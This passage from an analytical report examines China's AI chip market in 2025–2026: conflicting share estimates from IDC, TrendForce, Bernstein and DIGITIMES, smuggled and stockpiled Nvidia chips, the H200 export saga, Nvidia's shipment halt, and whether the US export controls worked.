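TrendForce most likely counts units, as IDC does, so card prices probably explain little of the gap between their figures. Prices may matter more in the comparison with Bernstein, whose July 2025 report measured the market in dollars. If Nvidia had 55% of the cards and 40% of the spending, its average card cost only about 55% as much as the average card from other vendors. This would make sense if IDC's count includes many cheap Nvidia cards. The price difference would not reconcile IDC's and Bernstein's figures if the two firms covered different products.

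### Stock bought before April

Both counts should include the H20s that Nvidia delivered between January and 9 April 2025. They could differ over chips that arrived in late 2024 and went into servers in 2025, because a firm could date a card by either the chip's shipment or the finished server's delivery. IDC may have used the server's delivery date, since its report covered an "AI accelerator server market", but the published figures are for cards shipped and do not show which date it used.

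Chinese customers had stockpiled H20s, so some chips probably did move from one year to the next in this way, but they cannot account for the whole difference. Even if all of the roughly 1 million H20s from 2024 had been counted again in 2025, about 500,000 of the 1.5 million foreign cards in dispute would remain unexplained.

### Unofficial imports

Smuggled chips are another possibility, because a survey of suppliers can record them as sold to another country. In one US case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI's smuggling study estimates that about 280,000 chips reached China unofficially in 2025, with a 90% range of 110,000 to 751,000. ChinaTalk's model gives 216,000. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8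 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

If IDC counted these chips and TrendForce did not, the central estimate of 280,000 would account for less than a fifth of the disputed cards, and the top of the range for about half. Even at the top of the range, 500,000 H20s and 751,000 smuggled chips add up to about 1.25 million, well short of IDC's Nvidia total of 2.2 million. Cheaper products or chips from earlier stock must make up much of the rest, unless IDC's number is wrong.

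The same estimates can also produce a foreign share close to TrendForce's. About 500,000 H20s, 32,500 AMD chips and 280,000 smuggled chips make roughly 810,000 foreign chips. Combined with IDC's 1.65 million Chinese cards, they give a foreign share of 33%, one point below TrendForce's. But the range for smuggling alone varies that share from 28% to 44%, and TrendForce has not said that it counts smuggled chips. The agreement may be luck, like the match between 40% and 41%.

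Smuggled chips make up a much larger share of the Nvidia computing power entering China than of the units, because smugglers favour the chips that the United States bans. Epoch AI estimates that the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 had the theoretical speed of 480,000 H100s, since many belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, the 500,000 H20s imported legally equal only about 75,000 H100s. Measured by raw speed, smugglers therefore brought in roughly six times as much Nvidia computing power in 2025 as the legal H20 trade, though this comparison ignores memory, the H20's main strength.

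## 2026, the H200, new forecasts and the limits of Chinese supply

### American approval for the H200

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is from the same Hopper generation as the H20 but has more than six times its processing power, according to *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025) by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The H200's processing power is about nine times the maximum in the US export rules. Trump had declined to allow the B30A, a Chinese version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip. TrendForce expected Washington to keep China one or two chip generations behind the rest of the world.

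In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications to export the H200 to China case by case, subject to security conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It also charged a 25% tariff, which it could collect because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips, or a million in total if all ten had the same limit (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

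### China's import limits

Seven months later, in mid-July, Kessler, the Commerce Department official, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000. Beijing was granting import licences case by case, and most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Companies could use those chips in data centres abroad, but they would not add to the foreign share of China's market.

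By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said Beijing was refusing large-scale imports even though Chinese technology firms wanted the chips. The H20 had faced the same obstacle in August 2025, but the H200 is a far better chip, so poor performance cannot explain this refusal.

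### The November halt

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. That was up from $50 million of H20s a year earlier, but only about 2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion. Before the export controls, China provided 20–25% of the company's revenue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At the H20's top price of $13,000, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 185,000 chips, and the H200 is probably more expensive. Most of the Hong Kong stock therefore cannot be part of that quarter's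 sales.

Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Beijing was already turning away most of the chips, so Nvidia had little to lose. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the US government issued new export rules the day before the call, and that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls on the day of the call. Harvey Jones, the board's new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

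Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 arrangement, had also resigned the week before, partly over a relationship with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Occhino (2026), in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*, and he has since defended licensed sales again.

Nvidia chips still enter China despite the halt, because it covers only licensed products. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

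### TrendForce's forecasts for 2026

TrendForce published three forecasts for 2026 as these events unfolded, and the expected foreign share fell each time.

| Date of forecast | Market named | Domestic suppliers | In-house chips | Foreign chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | High-end AI chips | about 50% | about 20% (inferred) | nearly 30% |
| June 2026 | AI servers | 56% | 23% | 21% |
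| August 2026 | High-end AI chips | nearly 90% together with in-house | | just over 10% (inferred) |

The December forecast came one day after the H200 announcement. TrendForce expected the high-end market to grow by more than 60% in 2026 and Chinese cloud providers to buy the H200 "aggressively" if sales went well. It also warned that Chinese authorities might restrict the chip. The nearly 30% share it forecast for imports, including AMD's MI325, therefore depended on both the US and Chinese governments.

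By June the H200 trade had barely begun, so TrendForce had good reason to lower its projected foreign share. But the June figures, which Deng reports, cover the "AI server market", so part of the nine-point drop could come from calculating the share on a different base.

The August forecast roughly halved the foreign share again within seven weeks, though little had happened in between to justify the cut. TrendForce mentioned reports that China might ease its restrictions, but its supply-chain checks found H200 shipments "highly uncertain". It may have removed H200s that it was still expecting in June. The August forecast also returned to the high-end market, which probably contributed to the drop. US rules restrict Nvidia's best chips but not many of its cheaper cards, so foreign firms should have a smaller share of the high end than of all AI servers. The December and August forecasts both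 use the high-end label, so the fall from nearly 30% to just over 10% between them is the safer comparison.

The stock in Hong Kong is large enough to account for most of that fall. DIGITIMES forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end chips in 2026. Adding 185,000 H200s, the most that $2.4 billion is likely to have bought, gives a foreign share of 8%. If Beijing had also admitted the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the share would have been about 27%. This estimate leaves out AMD and smuggled chips and assumes that the two firms mean similar things by "high-end". Still, it suggests that TrendForce's December forecast of American supply was reasonable but that the firm misjudged how many of those chips China would let in.

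Foreign suppliers can lose market share without selling fewer chips. Suppose the market grows by 60%, the rate TrendForce forecast for high-end chips. For every 100 chips sold in 2025, 34 of them foreign, 160 would be sold in 2026. At the 21% foreign share forecast in June, about 34 would still be foreign, while the number of Chinese chips would rise from 66 to 126. At the share forecast in August, the number of foreign chips would fall by about half.

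### Other forecasts and IDC's half-year count

Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to about 8% and Chinese vendors to approach 80%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease from 66% to 8%* applies this forecast to both "this year" and "the coming years", but a TMTPost headline from December 2025 applies it to 2026. If AMD and other foreign suppliers have the remaining 12%, the total foreign share is about 20%, close to TrendForce's 21%. In July 2025, Bernstein had expected Chinese vendors to reach only 55% by 2027.

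DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) gives a number of chips rather than a foreign share. Its figure for 2026 is 2.123 million, 136% more than in 2025, which implies about 0.9 million in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards for that year. Both figures can be right if nearly half of IDC's cards were too weak for DIGITIMES's high-end category.

IDC has also counted shipments for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and had 34% of the market, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, up from more than 300,000. T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. The remaining 19% includes smaller Chinese firms and presumably AMD, so Chinese firms' combined share was between 47% and 66%.

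The figure of 678,000 chips shipped by Nvidia is hard to reconcile with official sales of its restricted chips. Almost no H200s had reached China by July, and H20 sales had nearly stopped the previous autumn. IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34% share or whether they included the banned B200 and B300, according to ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Cheaper cards, older stock and smuggled chips could again explain the difference.

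The half-year figures also bear on the dispute over IDC's count for 2025. A 44% fall to 678,000 means that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million cards in the first half of 2025 and about a million of its 2.2 million in the second half, when it was selling almost no H20s. This is further evidence that IDC counts many Nvidia products other than the H20, so its 34% and TrendForce's "nearly 90%" Chinese share of the high end are less contradictory than they look.

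IDC's figures do not show the strong growth that TrendForce forecast. Nvidia's 678,000 chips made up 34% of the market, which implies a total of about 2 million for the half-year. That is the same pace as in 2025, when IDC counted 4 million for the full year. Compared with the average half-year in 2025, Nvidia's volume fell by about 420,000 chips, and the combined volume of all other suppliers rose by about as much. The second half could be stronger, and probably has to be for DIGITIMES's forecast to hold. Up to June, however, Chinese suppliers had mostly replaced missing Nvidia cards without enlarging the market.

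Buyers outside the big technology companies still spend most of their accelerator budgets on foreign chips. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. These companies put 30% of their accelerator budgets into domestic products and planned to raise that to 46% over the next 12 months. The survey is small and measures spending plans, whereas TrendForce's numbers also cover the cloud providers, which buy far more chips.

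### Does a high share mean self-sufficiency?

The Chinese share of sales can approach 100% long before Chinese factories can meet demand, because Beijing keeps foreign chips out. Chinese technology firms wanted the H200s in Hong Kong, and smugglers still find customers for banned chips. Both facts suggest that domestic supply falls short.

The main limit is the number of good chips that Chinese factories can make. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, still depends on 7-nanometre technology because US and allied controls deny it better equipment. DIGITIMES also cites low yields, so many of the chips on each wafer do not work. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Huawei plans for its two Ascend 950 chips for 2026 to have less processing power than the 910C it was already selling. The think tank suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make advanced chips and that TSMC may have made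 most or all of the earlier ones. If so, Huawei made some of its recent chips from a stock of foreign parts that it cannot replace.

Memory is the other constraint. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies that year but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips for lack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). IDC's later count of 812,000 Huawei cards suggests that the estimate was too pessimistic, perhaps because Huawei had more memory in storage than SemiAnalysis assumed. But in its July 2026 report, Bloomberg Intelligence described HBM as the new bottleneck and expected a global memory shortage to limit the growth of Chinese firms such as SMIC.

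TrendForce has become more optimistic about Chinese supply. In July 2025 it expected no significant improvement until after 2026, and in December it wrote that shortages of factory capacity and HBM were holding back Chinese designers. By August 2026 it described China's advanced chipmaking, packaging and cooling as maturing, but it did not include HBM.

Chinese companies partly make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips and can outperform Nvidia's 72-chip systems in a number format common in AI training, according to Tom's Hardware, but it consumes about four times as much power. It also uses more than five times as many chips, which is a drawback because China cannot make enough of them.

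DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to account for only about 13% of the world's high-end accelerators in 2026, which implies a total of about 16 million. Their share of computing power must be much smaller. In one scenario, the Council on Foreign Relations assumes Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia makes 6.75 million. Huawei would then have 30% as many chips as Nvidia but only 4% as much computing power.

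China depends on Nvidia most for frontier training, or training the most advanced models, a distinction Li (2026) drew in the July 2026 DIGITIMES article *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Weak chips and slow connections do more harm in training than in inference because training a large model requires many chips to work together. Many Chinese AI systems also use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving them to domestic chips is difficult and expensive.

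According to Gao, Beijing is preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with domestic companies providing at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. The 80% minimum would keep the domestic share high whether or not SMIC can fill the orders.

### What the export controls achieved

The Council on Foreign Relations argued in December 2025 that Huawei could not close the gap and that the export controls should stay. It compared the two companies' published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. It also multiplied each chip's performance by the expected number of chips, and found that even in its aggressive case, Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 to 2% in 2027. It estimated that exporting 3 million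 H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Nvidia argues that the controls have given the Chinese market to its competitors. In April 2026 Huang said that to concede the market was "a disservice to our country", and EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* reports his warning that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* similarly argues that uncertainty about American supplies persuaded Chinese firms to develop alternatives, and that Huawei used the protection to expand its research and production. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the machines to make them.

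Huawei's production is the easiest part of the think tank's argument to check.

| Huawei AI chips | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| DIGITIMES forecast | | more than 1.06 million (calculated) |
| IDC count | about 812,000 | 572,000 in the first half |

Huawei reached the aggressive case in 2025, so the think tank's median was far too low. In 2026 its pace has been closer to the median. If Huawei ships as many chips in the second half as in the first, its total for the year will be about 1.14 million.

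The conclusion about computing power still holds despite this error. Scaling the think tank's 4% down to 1.14 million chips gives Huawei a little over 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026. Nvidia has probably grown faster than the 50% increase in chips used in the estimate, since its data-centre revenue rose by 110% in a year. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei even lower, with 750,000 of its newest chips providing less than 1% of the computing capacity of its American competitors.

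Later events also cast doubt on the think tank's claim that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Washington then offered the H200, a much better chip, and Beijing refused most of those too. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell, but it has left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong during a shortage, so it seems willing to make large sacrifices to protect its own industry.

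This also weakens Nvidia's case. Huawei's shipments rose by up to 90% in a year while Nvidia's fell by 44%, as Huang's argument implies they would. But American rules did not keep the H200 out of China in 2026, and relaxing them did not restore Nvidia's sales. Huang could answer that years of controls had made Beijing determined to do without American chips. That is plausible, but China also had its own reasons to pursue self-reliance, and the 2026 figures do not show how much each contributed.
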